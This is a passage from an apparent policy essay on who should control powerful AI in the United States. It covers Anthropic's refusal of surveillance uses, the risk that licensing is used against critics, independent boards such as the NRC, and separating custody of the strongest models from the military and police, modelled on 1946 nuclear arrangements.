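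The two uses Anthropic refused to allow are therefore the ones that would matter most to a government that wanted to keep power illegally. Thompson, who would rather trust the American government than Amodei, says he has "tremendous discomfort" about surveillance by AI. If the government nationalised the developers, no company could refuse. Leaving them alone would mean trusting a few executives, who might one day want power for themselves.

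A licensing agency is less of a threat than a state monopoly, but it could still be used against critics. Judge Lin found that the government had used a law against sabotage to punish Anthropic for its opinions, and her final ruling took six months. Developers that needed permission for every large training run would have much more to lose, so most would probably keep quiet. If officials delayed a company's permit for six months because its head had criticised the president, the company might win in court and still have fallen behind its rivals for good.

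Congress could make this less likely by writing the grounds for refusal into the law, setting a deadline for each decision and giving judges only weeks to review it. It could also put a board in charge instead of one official. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, is run by five commissioners, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But a board doesn't guarantee independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

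Another possible protection is to separate the people who hold a dangerous technology from those who want to use it, as the 1946 arrangement did. Civilians kept the bombs, and the military could have them only on the president's order. For AI, the agency that tests models could be separate from the military and the police, who could be required to get a warrant or a congressional committee's approval before using the strongest models on Americans. That would slow some legitimate investigations, but few are so urgent that one person has to decide alone, as a president might with missiles on the way.
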